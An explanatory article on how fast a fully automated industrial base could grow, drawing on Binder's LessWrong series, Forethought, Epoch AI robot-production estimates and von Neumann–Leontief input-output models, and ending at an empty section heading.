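# Peak growth rates of an AI-driven industrial base: doubling times from months to weeks and what limits them

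## Doubling times, growth rates and what changes when machines replace workers

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which automated factories build more automated factories, and physical output grows far faster than it does today. Factories, machine tools and power plants are built using other factories, machine tools and power plants, so a stock of industrial equipment can in principle copy itself. But it has always needed people to run it, and it cannot produce more of them. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do every task that production needs, output could compound at the rate at which machinery reproduces itself.

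Most of the detailed modelling of that rate comes from one person. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, published a four-part series on the web forum LessWrong in 2026. A shorter essay, Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, sets out the argument for general readers. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

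### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases in proportion to its own size. The growth rate, written λ, is the constant of proportion. If λ is 0.7 per year, a stock of 1,000 machines is adding machines at a pace of 700 a year, and the pace rises as the stock does. After t years the stock has multiplied by e^(λt). It has doubled when that factor reaches 2, which gives

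doubling time = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ.

| Growth rate λ (per year) | Doubling time | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 23 years | 3% |
| 0.7 | about one year | twofold |
| 8.3 | about one month | about 4,000-fold |
| 36 | about one week | about 4 quadrillion-fold |

The continuous growth rate λ differs from the annual percentage increase in output. The difference is negligible at 3%, but a λ of 0.7 compounds to an increase of about 100%, not 70%.

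The growth rate in the last row can last only a short time. One kilogram of machinery that doubled every week for a year would become about four trillion tonnes, roughly two thousand times the world's yearly steel output.

Short doubling times also make a small head start more important. At 3% growth a year, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival produces about 6% more. If both countries double their output every year, the one two years ahead produces four times as much. Binder therefore treats the growth rate as a matter of military power as well as wealth.

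### Why extra machines do little today

By Binder's account, people in the United States consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment. So little goes to expansion mainly because workers are scarce, rather than because people save too little. A company gains little from a second factory if it cannot find workers to run it.

Owners of capital (the machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure used in production) receive about a third of all income. In the standard textbook model with that share, doubling all capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. The true gain is probably no larger. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic theory, cites evidence that machines substitute for workers no more easily than that model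 assumes. Wear also doubles when capital doubles. Each further round of investment therefore adds less output and more upkeep, until replacing worn-out capital takes up all investment. Rich economies keep growing because technology makes each worker more productive, by around 2% a year.

Now suppose that factories can make workers too. Let K be the stock of capital, including the robots and computers that do the work. Let b be the output that each unit of capital yields per year, after paying for materials, and let d be the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Output is b × K. If the owners put all of it back into new capital, the stock grows by bK − dK per year, and so

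λ = b − d.

Trammell and Korinek interpret their version of b as the number of machines a machine can build per year. If b is 0.8 and d is 0.1, for example, the growth rate λ is 0.7 and the stock doubles in about a year. Doubling the machines no longer leaves half of them idle, because the robots that run them double too, so b and the growth rate stay the same.

This derivation does not depend on invention. Binder argues that once workers can be manufactured, a country at the technological frontier can keep growing without new ideas, which economists usually consider necessary. Trammell and Korinek reach the same result in their model, where output grows exponentially even if b never changes.

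Reinvestment matters as much as automation, though. If the owners reinvest only a share s of output, the formula becomes λ = s × b − d. With the same illustrative numbers, reinvesting half gives a λ of 0.3 and a doubling time of 2.3 years. Reinvesting a fifth, roughly today's share, gives 0.06 and a doubling time of nearly 12 years, so full automation with today's consumption habits would produce a boom much like past ones. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Since halving reinvestment at least doubles the doubling time in this model, that estimate implies a doubling time of ten months or less when people consume nothing, somewhat faster than the "roughly every year" in the same essay.

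The model is deliberately crude. It has one kind of machine, no delay between paying for a factory and using it, and unlimited land and ore. A real industrial base needs thousands of different goods in the right proportions, so the many-industry calculation replaces b with official data on what each industry buys from the others.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Writers use the word "explosion" for two growth paths. In the first, b stays constant and output doubles every year, which is steady exponential growth like today's but much faster. In the second, b rises because better designs make machines cheaper to build, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

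*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes the acceleration to falling costs. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. In past data for the whole economy, costs halved after about three doublings of cumulative production. At that rate, if the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months, so infinitely many doublings would take six years in total. No physical process can double infinitely many times, so the acceleration has to stop at some maximum rate that technology permits. Binder's yearly doubling, by contrast, assumes fixed technology and involves no acceleration.

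### Physical output and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up goods and services at their market prices, so it becomes a poor guide to growth when some of those prices collapse. Suppose people spend half their money on cars and half on haircuts. Robots then raise the output of cars a thousandfold, the price of a car falls to a thousandth, and haircuts stay as they were. Total spending is unchanged. The same change in output counts as 500-fold growth at the old prices but only a doubling at the new ones. A chained index, which links small changes from year to year, would show growth of about 32-fold.

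For this reason Binder estimates the growth of physical output and does not convert it into GDP. The underlying tables are in dollars, but at the prices of a fixed year, so the figures stand in for tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. If every industry grows at the same rate, the choice of prices also has no effect on the measured growth rate, because the output of every good doubles in the same time. Most of this output is machinery, materials, energy and factories, so doubling it is quite different from doubling what households enjoy.

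### Maximum rates, forecasts and the range of answers

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from a slight increase to doubling times of days. Most economists in Cunningham's table of forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) expect AI to add between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to yearly growth. Binder and Forethought estimate that a fully automated industrial base would double in about a year with present-day technology. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) estimates that redesigning production for speed, still with existing technology, would shorten this to months. Forethought puts the limit at doubling times of weeks or days, on the grounds that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

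The two estimates of a year are not fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting one of its two methods.

Most of the fast figures are maximum rates, not forecasts. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) gives 0.59 to 0.95 per year, a doubling every 9 to 14 months, as the fastest growth that current production methods allow if the economy already has the ideal mix of industries and people consume nothing. Allowing for a plausible amount of consumption lowers the range to 0.32 to 0.57 per year. Neither range accounts for the chance that full automation never arrives or that governments restrict it. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, thought that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood",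 which seems right.

The distinction also explains much of the gap with economists' forecasts, most of which assume only limited automation. According to Cunningham's summary, the lowest estimate, by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Goldman Sachs excluded outdoor and physical labour from its forecast. The two outliers in the table assume very extensive automation and forecast growth of about 18% and 30% a year, which would double GDP in roughly four years and under three years respectively. Binder's Part 1 concludes that predicting slow growth implicitly means predicting that full automation will not happen. That is fair for most of the forecasts in the table, although some economists, including Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the slowest-improving tasks would hold back the rest.

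### Full automation, and what robots can do in late 2026

Full automation means that AI and robots can do every task in mining, construction, machining, assembly, transport and power supply, so production requires no human labour. Binder points out that how fast the industrial base can grow doesn't depend on whether machines can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Forethought describes an array of machines, spread over many factories, that together make every part of the array, so no single robot has to build a copy of itself.

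Binder expects robots to follow soon after AGI. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job already has the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate a machine, and that the hardware is good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch.

Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, is much less sure about the hardware. A human hand has around 17,000 touch sensors and about two dozen degrees of freedom. Some robot hands match it on individual measures, but none comes close on flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability together, and the tiny touch sensors used in robot hands do not survive heavy use. The remote manipulators are good evidence that crude hands under skilled control can do a great deal of industrial work, but weaker evidence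 that they can do every task in a supply chain, as full automation requires. Binder answers that factories designed for machines would need less dexterity. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it at scale.

Present-day robots are well short of the condition, as people in the industry acknowledged in the summer of 2026. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, 2026) described a training centre in Liuzhou where a novice trainer needed about 300 attempts to get one usable movement from a humanoid, and an experienced trainer about 50. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, called much of what the public sees "dancing disguised as working". Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said that true dexterity remained a distant goal and that robots learn far less efficiently than people, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can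 now walk a humanoid across the room*.

Progress in robot control sped up in the autumn of 2026. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control software, tracks the odds that the best system outscores a reference model from 2024. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. The top-ranked systems are now general-purpose AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which control a robot by writing code. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months.

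A model can have high odds of beating an older one and still have modest ability. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark that uses real robots, the top model finishes one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 in computing charges for each success. Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, the model will finish nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend depends heavily on two model releases eight days apart, which account for roughly a fivefold rise in the odds. The current and projected costs both work out at $230 to $240 per hour of robot time, against the $30 an hour that Binder assumes for a human worker. The projected saving comes entirely from failing less often, so cheap machine labour would also require the price of running the models to fall.

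Tests on working production lines are still small. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Humanoid robots running it sorted loose metal brackets into containers at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate, in a test that Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes as a proof of concept. If a job took twenty such steps in a row and nobody corrected the errors, a robot with that success rate would finish it 44% of the time. Results outside the plants were more uneven. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), reports that success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking a mug off its hook and setting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for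 sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

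## What today's factories and robots imply

Robot makers produce about 50 million machines a year, most of them vacuum cleaners and drones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates output for 2025 and derives doubling times from the trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
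|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Factories have used robot arms for decades, and the market for them grows slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024 and above the IFR's forecast of 575,000. The number in operation rose 9% to 5 million. Forethought put the last doubling of the world's robots at six years, and the new count is consistent with six or a little more. At 9% a year, the next doubling would take eight years. The IFR expects installations to reach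 806,000 in 2029, and at that growth rate annual installations would double in about nine years.

Even that is fast compared with manufacturing as a whole. US manufacturing's value added (the value of its output minus the materials and services it buys) grew by only 5% after inflation between 2022 and 2025 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Real Value Added by Industry*, 2026). At that pace it would double in about 42 years.

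In its first tally of humanoids, the IFR counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, less than half of Epoch's figure. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the IFR counted only models taller than 140 cm for commercial and professional work, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That excludes child-sized machines such as the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids of all models by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

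The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, as Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 22,000 from Counterpoint and 19,100 from another firm, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure above 40,000, according to Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The total is uncertain by a factor of two, but the growth is clearer. IDC's count is 5.3 times that of a year earlier, which is a doubling every five months. Counterpoint's is nearly four times that of a year earlier, which is a doubling every six months.

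### Why fast growth from a small base says little

A humanoid industry that doubles every six months is weak evidence that a whole industrial base could do the same, partly because many of the robots are bought for research and testing. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said that research institutions and companies collecting AI training data bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. Carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). These buyers can keep sales doubling for a while, but they need far fewer robots than factories would if the robots did useful work.

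Supply matters more for the growth rate. A small industry can grow by taking parts, materials and workers from much larger ones. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's existing output of precision gears would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times as many as were made in 2025. Humanoid production could therefore double almost five times, which would take two and a half years at the present pace, before more gear factories were needed. After that, the gear industry would have to double each time humanoid production did. Later, the suppliers of steel, machine tools and electricity would have to as well. As a product's share of the economy rises, its growth rate has to approach that of the industries that supply it.

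If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 17 billion a year in 2035, or two for every person alive. At 80 kg each, that year's robots would weigh about 1.3 billion tonnes, roughly 70% of the world's current annual steel output.

The trend is still somewhat informative. Denain and Rivière note that the humanoid market is growing faster than the markets for many products did at a similar stage, and that makers have barely begun to automate their own production lines. Mature markets can also speed up again, as the market for robot arms did when Chinese manufacturing expanded in the 2010s. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Bank of America expects humanoid growth to slow towards such rates. According to Reuters, it predicts shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in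 2030, a doubling about every 13 months.

### How quickly production could rise if robots became useful

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited. They look first at past emergencies. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. For American tanks, the yearly multiple rose from 2.6 to 4.5. In the cases they consider most comparable, the multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes synthetic rubber, where the factor was above 4, and the small drones used in Ukraine, where it was about 1.2.

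In one scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoid robots a year and output is doubling every nine months. Wartime-style acceleration would then raise production to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Their separate check on factories and parts gives lower figures. Floor space and staff are minor problems. Ten million humanoids a year would need about ten square kilometres of factory, some 40,000 people to build it and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run it. The floor space estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the American company Agility will meet its target of 6,000 robots a year at its own plant, at least 12 times what the plant makes now. However, the resulting output per square foot is close to that of a car factory. Time is a harder limit, since new plants take at least six to nine months to build even in China, and much of 2028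 would pass before they produced anything.

Gears are the scarcest part. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints need a reducer, a compact gearbox that trades speed for force. The humanoid in Epoch's parts list uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 robots if no other industry takes any. Torque sensors and precision encoders are the next limits, at 1.25 million robots a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

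Reducer makers can expand because their tolerances are in micrometres, rather than the nanometres of chip-making, and they need no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. More dexterous robots would use up some of that gain. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and designs like that could triple the number of reducers per robot.

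Given these limits, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, according to the report, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Quadrupeds are simpler to build, and the report's central estimate for them is 8 to 15 million a year.

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) reached a figure about a hundred times higher by comparing the weights of cars and robots. The world makes 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If car plants could turn half that tonnage into robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks possible in under five years. Without the car plants, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled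 every year.

However, a robot needs very different parts from a car of the same weight. Based on Epoch's parts list, a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. One of Todd's readers similarly objected that the supply of precision components limits production more than factory space does, and expected the scale-up to take 20 years. Todd's conversion is best read as showing that the world has enough metal and assembly capacity for a billion robots, but it doesn't show that suppliers could deliver the joints in five years.

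Superintelligent AI might shorten these timelines. Todd guesses that it would make the scale-up two to ten times faster than past ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Neither guess comes with a model of the supply chain. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. Their figures therefore describe how fast today's economy could deliver the first large fleet, not how fast that fleet could then reproduce the industry behind it.

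### What factories produce compared with what they are worth

Forethought's research note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, makes a simple version of that calculation. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new equipment a year could replicate its own value in one year. If it produces half as much, it needs two. (The note's summary table prints the fraction upside down, but the worked examples have it the right way round.)

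Davidson and Hadshar apply this to all of US manufacturing in 2022, where physical capital of "$5.4bn" and value added of "$2.6bn" give a ratio of about two years. Both figures should be in trillions, but the error doesn't change the ratio. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) lists value added of $2,684.5 billion. *United States NIPA 2023*, from the data company CEIC, reproduces the official series for capital, with $2,810 billion in nondurable goods industries and lines for durable goods that add up to $2,654 billion. The total is $5.46 trillion, or 2.04 years of value added.

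Two years is how long the existing capital would take to produce its own value if the new capital produced nothing in the meantime. In the formula λ = b − d, the ratio gives b = 1/2.04, or 0.49 per year. If factories put all their output into new capital and nothing wore out, the stock would double in 0.693/0.49, or 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take 1.8 years, and at 15% it would take almost exactly two. Leaving out both compounding and wear therefore changes the estimate little.

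Labour is a bigger problem, because value added includes workers' pay. Davidson and Hadshar put labour at "very roughly half" of costs. Manufacturing wages and salaries were $1,024 billion in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* (2026). That is 38% of value added without counting employers' pension and insurance contributions, so Davidson and Hadshar's figure is probably not far off. If robots cost as much to run as those wages, the remaining output would take 3.3 years to equal the value of the capital. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper, and they argue that running factories day and night would more than make up for the remaining cost.

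They then divide by two to four to allow for better management by AI, which brings the estimate to a year or less. This step decides the result and has the least evidence behind it. They start from findings that the best workers produce up to twice as much as the average worker and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Together these would give a sixfold gain, which they reduce because new factories are hard to build quickly. But top firms may also have better products and newer machines, which AI managers could not supply to every factory for free.

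Manufacturing also depends on mines, power stations and railways whose capital does not appear in its own accounts. A rough check is to compare all US business capital with all business output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts private nonresidential capital at $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022, and its *Gross value added* (2026) puts nonfarm business value added at $19.9 trillion. The ratio is 1.7 years, close to the figure for manufacturing alone.

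The agreement is reassuring but loose. The ratio for business as a whole is too low in one respect, because it includes law firms and restaurants, which own little heavy equipment and would have almost no place in an economy built to copy itself. But official capital figures also count software and past research, which inflates the ratio because a second factory could use them without paying for them again.

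### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a single robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and AI that controlled it as well as the best workers control their own bodies would double that, to $240,000 of work a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000. At $100,000, which Davidson and Hadshar take as typical, a robot would earn back its price in five months.

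They do not accept five months as a doubling time, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the factory that made it. Suppose a company spreads the cost of its factory over ten years. Each year's robots then carry a tenth of that cost. If the number of robots and factories had to double in one year, that year's robots would have to carry all of it, ten times as much. For a doubling time of T years the multiple is 10/T. In the extreme case where the whole price of a robot is factory cost, the robot breaks even when

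240,000 × T = 100,000 × 10/T,

which gives a T of about two years. If factory costs are half the price and the other half stays the same, T is about a year and a half.

Rushing construction adds further costs. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a new factory takes one to two years to build. A five-month doubling would require building it in weeks. They conclude that these two problems lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, assuming that human mental work makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free.

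They trust this method less than the comparison of output with capital. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the end of the appendix gives "a few years". The wider range seems to better reflect how rough the adjustments are.

Binder calculates a much shorter payback. A $30,000 robot that replaces one $30-an-hour worker around the clock earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Forethought values the robot's work at nearly the same rate, since $240,000 a year is about $27 for each hour of the year. Its payback of five months is longer almost entirely because it assumes a more expensive robot.

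Binder's price is reasonable for mass production. Unitree sells the G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming at $20,000 for the full-size Optimus. Ordinary industrial robots already cost about that much. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (IFR, 2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, and *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (IFR, 2025) reports that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, which works out to about $31,000 each. But no humanoid on sale can yet do the full job of the worker in the calculation.

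Both payback times also leave out the cost of running the AI. Todd estimated that this might start at $10 an hour, which would lengthen Binder's payback time from six weeks to nine. Playground's figures imply a cost of $230 or more an hour for the hardest tasks, and the robot would never earn back its price at that rate.

### Why payback time is not doubling time

Payback time compares the price of one robot with the wages it saves, while doubling time also depends on everything the robot works with. US manufacturers own about $5.30 of capital for every dollar they pay in yearly wages. At that ratio, a worker who earns $30 an hour for a 40-hour week, or about $62,000 a year, works with about $330,000 of capital and accounts for about $164,000 of value added a year. Replacing that worker with a $30,000 robot that works the same hours adds only 9% to the capital. The robot and the other capital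 together would take 2.2 years to produce value added equal to their own value, compared with two years for the capital alone. If the robot cost $100,000, its payback time would more than triple, but the 2.2 years would rise only to about 2.6.

The same thing happens further back in the supply chain. The price of a robot includes a tiny charge for wear on the mine that supplied the copper and the power station that ran the smelter. Someone buying even a thousand robots relies on existing mines and power stations and does not have to pay for new ones. When every industry doubles at once, there is no spare capacity, so the economy has to build a second mine, smelter and power station before it can double its output of robots.

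The value of the robot's work would change too, because a robot earns $30 an hour only while people are scarce enough to command that wage. As robots multiply, the price of an hour's labour falls towards the cost of supplying it by machine, and the payback time in dollars grows even if the robots work as before. The short payback still matters as an incentive, because an investment that returns its cost in six weeks, or even five months, would attract enormous amounts of money.

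Binder uses the robot's payback time only to show that machine labour would be cheap. It estimates that the whole economy would double in a year, which is almost nine times as long as the payback. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely change that growth rate, because they are such a small part of total output.

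## How fast the whole supply chain could copy itself

A ratio of capital to output treats the economy as if it made a single product. A real supply chain can have plenty of machine tools and still run short of steel, and the shortage then limits how fast the whole chain can grow. To find how fast all industries could grow together, we need to know what each one uses from the others, what equipment it has and how quickly that equipment wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to solve this problem in the 1930s, and the economist Wassily Leontief began collecting suitable data in the same decade.

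### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, described an economy in which industries make goods from one another's goods. He had presented the paper at Princeton in 1932. Each process in the model turns one list of goods into another over a fixed period. A worn machine counts as a different good from a new one, so a workshop that uses a new lathe for a year has a one-year-old lathe among its products.

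He assumed that doubling the inputs always doubles the output, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that owners reinvest all income beyond what workers need to live. He then looked for states in which the economy grows while its proportions stay the same.

In any mix of industries, each good has a ratio of the amount produced in a period to the amount used up. If the ratio is 1.5 for steel, 1.3 for electricity and 1.1 for copper, the economy as a whole can expand by only 10% per period, because there is not enough copper for more. Moving some resources from steel to copper raises the lowest ratio and speeds up growth. A mix is best when its lowest ratio is as high as possible. Von Neumann proved that such a mix always exists, though several mixes may achieve the maximum rate.

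He also proved that the rate of interest in this economy equals its rate of growth. If output doubled every year, someone who lent a dollar for a year would expect two dollars back. Projects that are slow to build or take decades to pay off would be very expensive at that rate.

Unlimited labour is an unrealistic assumption for an economy that relies on human workers, but full automation would make it much more reasonable. Unlimited natural resources would still be an idealisation.

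### Leontief's tables

Leontief's input-output tables show what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that aluminium smelters buy. Statisticians compile them by asking businesses what they buy and from whom, and adding up the answers. According to Binder, Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The steel projection is good evidence that the inputs industries need per unit of output change slowly over five years of ordinary growth. It is weaker evidence about an economy whose industries change size tenfold relative to one another.

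The growth calculation uses three tables, all per unit of an industry's yearly output:

- A is the amount of each good that the industry uses up.
- B is the amount of each good that it holds as capital.
- D is the amount of that capital that wears out in a year.

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. The economy uses up Ax, replaces Dx of worn-out capital and holds a capital stock of Bx. If everything grows at the rate λ, the stock needs an addition of λBx each year. When people consume nothing, these uses account for all output:

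x = Ax + Dx + λBx, or λBx = (I − A − D)x,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. With only one good, the equation reduces to λ = b − d, the formula for a single kind of machine.

The equation is easier to interpret when rearranged:

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/λ)x.

The left side is the output needed from each industry to build a second copy of the capital stock, counting the whole supply chain and allowing for upkeep. The right side is 1/λ years of present output. In a balanced economy, copying the stock therefore takes the same number of years of output from every industry.

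This also explains why one mix grows fastest. Suppose a second copy would take two years of steel output but only six months of machinery output. Much of the machinery industry is then useless for growth, because there is too little steel to go with its products. Shifting capital from machinery to steel shortens the two years and lengthens the six months, and growth speeds up until the two times are equal. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one mix with a positive amount of every industry makes these times equal, provided that each industry depends on all the others, directly or through its suppliers. The equation's other solutions would require some industries to produce negative amounts. Industries that supply only households are left out of the mix, since no producer needs them.

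### A worked example with two industries

Imagine an economy that makes only machinery and energy, with these invented recipes:

| Per unit of yearly output | Machinery industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery used up (A) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Energy used up (A) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Machinery held as capital (B) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Machinery worn out each year (D) | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Nobody holds energy as capital, so the two industries must use all the energy produced. If energy output is E and machinery output is M, then E = 0.2M + 0.1E, which gives E = 0.222M.

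Suppose the economy makes 100 units of machinery a year and 22.2 units of energy. The two industries use up 20 + 2.2 = 22.2 units of machinery and need another 8.2 to replace what wears out. That leaves 69.6 units for expansion. The capital stock is 60 + 22.2 = 82.2 units, so

λ = 69.6 / 82.2 ≈ 0.85 per year,

and the economy doubles in about ten months.

Any other mix grows more slowly at first. With twice as many energy plants, half of them would sit idle but still wear out, and the stock of machinery would grow at 0.64 per year. With half as many energy plants, the machinery factories would have enough energy to make only 50 units, and the stock would grow at 0.45 per year.

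### The American economy at four levels of use

Binder's Part 1 solves the same equation for the United States. The latest detailed American tables describe 2017 and cover 402 industries. The calculation uses 398 of them, those whose products the tables also track separately. The capital stock is about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures, plus about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and publicly owned power utilities. It leaves out software and past research, which inflate simpler ratios of capital to output. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year, and structures lose 2–4%.

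If labour cost nothing and factories ran as they did in 2017, the growth rate would be 0.61 per year, a doubling in 1.1 years. Growth could be faster because most factories stand idle for much of the week. A factory that runs twice as many hours needs half as much capital per unit of output, but the same amount of ore and electricity per tonne of steel, so B falls and A stays the same. In the two-industry example, doubling the hours in both industries would raise λ from 0.85 to 1.79.

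Binder considers four levels of use, based mainly on a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers:

- *Current*: factories run as they do now.
- *Full production*: factories keep their present shifts but leave no machine idle during them.
- *Emergency*: factories run day and night, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
- *168 hours a week*: no machine ever stops.

With free labour, the four levels give growth rates of 0.61, 0.77, 0.85 and 1.38 per year. The gain from continuous running varies widely between industries. Construction equipment works about 40 hours a week and mines about 46, so running all 168 hours of the week would multiply their output by around four. Utilities already run for the equivalent of 140 hours and would gain only a fifth.

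Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two levels, because robots would do maintenance faster than people but could not eliminate it. The 168-hour figures are therefore an upper limit, and every estimate based on them assumes no downtime.

### What machine workers cost

Robots and computers take resources to build and run, so Part 1 adds two industries to the table, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres.

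A robot body costs $30,000. Working almost around the clock, it replaces about four full-time workers, each of whom costs about $70,000 a year. An industry therefore needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for every dollar it now pays physical workers each year.

Every job also needs computing. An eight-chip AI server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and performs about 30 quadrillion operations a second. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about one quadrillion operations a second, an estimate from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. One server would then match about 30 brains. It can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while people work about 2,000, so it can replace about 130 workers. Spread across those workers, the server adds 5 cents of data-centre capital per dollar of yearly pay. At Binder's assumed rental price, the computing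 to replace one worker costs about $1,080 a year, or 54 cents per hour of work.

At these prices, machine labour lowers the growth rate under emergency use from 0.85 to 0.79 and adds about three weeks to the doubling time. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time is about eight months longer than with free labour. The effect is much less than tenfold because robot factories and data centres make up only 1.9% of output in the fastest-growing mix.

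Even so, Binder's essay goes too far in claiming that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. The increase cuts the rate by about 40% and lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years. This is a larger effect than that of ore depletion or construction delays in the same calculation, though it hardly matters if the question is whether output would double in one year or in 25.

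Computing is the more uncertain of the two costs. The range around Carlsmith's estimate spans four orders of magnitude, so if the estimate lies in the middle, the upper end is a hundred times higher. Current prices for the hardest robot tasks are even higher. Playground's figures imply $230 an hour, more than 400 times Binder's 54 cents. Binder expects the cost of a given level of ability to keep falling quickly, which would make the gap temporary.

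### From the first estimate to the final range

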